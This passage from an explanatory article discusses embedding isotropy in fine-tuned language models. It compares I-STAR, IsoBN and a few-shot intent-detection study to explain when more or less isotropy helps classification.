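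One explanation for the harm from isotropy is that a good classifier pulls examples of the same class together and pushes different classes apart, which stretches the cloud of embeddings along the directions that separate the classes. Full isotropy prevents tight clusters but still allows accurate classification. Suppose two classes lie at +1 and −1 along one of 768 directions, and every other direction has a variance of 1 unrelated to the class. The cloud is isotropic and a linear classifier can label every point correctly, yet two points are typically about 39 units apart whether or not they belong to the same class.

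The harm may instead come from forcing a pre-trained model to reorganise its embeddings quickly. The embeddings were already elongated before fine-tuning, and training on a single task leaves the model little time to adapt. Rudman and Eickhoff suggest applying the penalty during pre-training, which would be a fairer test of whether language models need elongated embeddings.

### When more isotropy helps

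Isotropic Batch Normalization (IsoBN), a 2020 method by Zhou and colleagues, spreads BERT's final vectors more evenly across directions before they reach the classifier. It centres the vectors and partly removes the correlations between their coordinates. According to *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, this brought minimal improvements on several GLUE datasets.

IsoBN and I-STAR used some of the same benchmark tasks, so task type can't fully explain why their results differ. IsoBN acts only on the classifier's input, whereas I-STAR changes geometry across the whole network. More even inputs can make a classifier easier to train, as z-scoring did for Sajjad and colleagues, and this doesn't require the earlier layers to become isotropic.

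A study of few-shot intent detection gives clearer evidence that isotropy helps. The task is to recognise what a user wants, such as checking a balance, from a few labelled examples of each intent. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2022) first fine-tuned a language model on labelled requests from public datasets and found that this made its embeddings less isotropic. When they added penalties during fine-tuning that restored some isotropy, the model performed better on new intents.

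The intent study differs from the I-STAR experiments in both the amount of data and the purpose of training. Rudman and Eickhoff's models had between about 2,500 and several hundred thousand examples of the task they were tested on, so they could safely stretch their embeddings along the directions that separated the task's classes. In the intent study, the model had to distinguish classes that were absent from the first stage of training. If that stage shrinks every direction that doesn't help separate the old classes, it may also shrink the ones that would separate the new classes, and a handful of examples is too few to recover them.

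The studies also measured isotropy differently. Zhang and colleagues used the partition score, so the rise they found may not correspond to a rise in IsoScore. Applying I-STAR to the intent-detection task, with both positive and negative λ, would separate the effect of the measure from the effect of the task.
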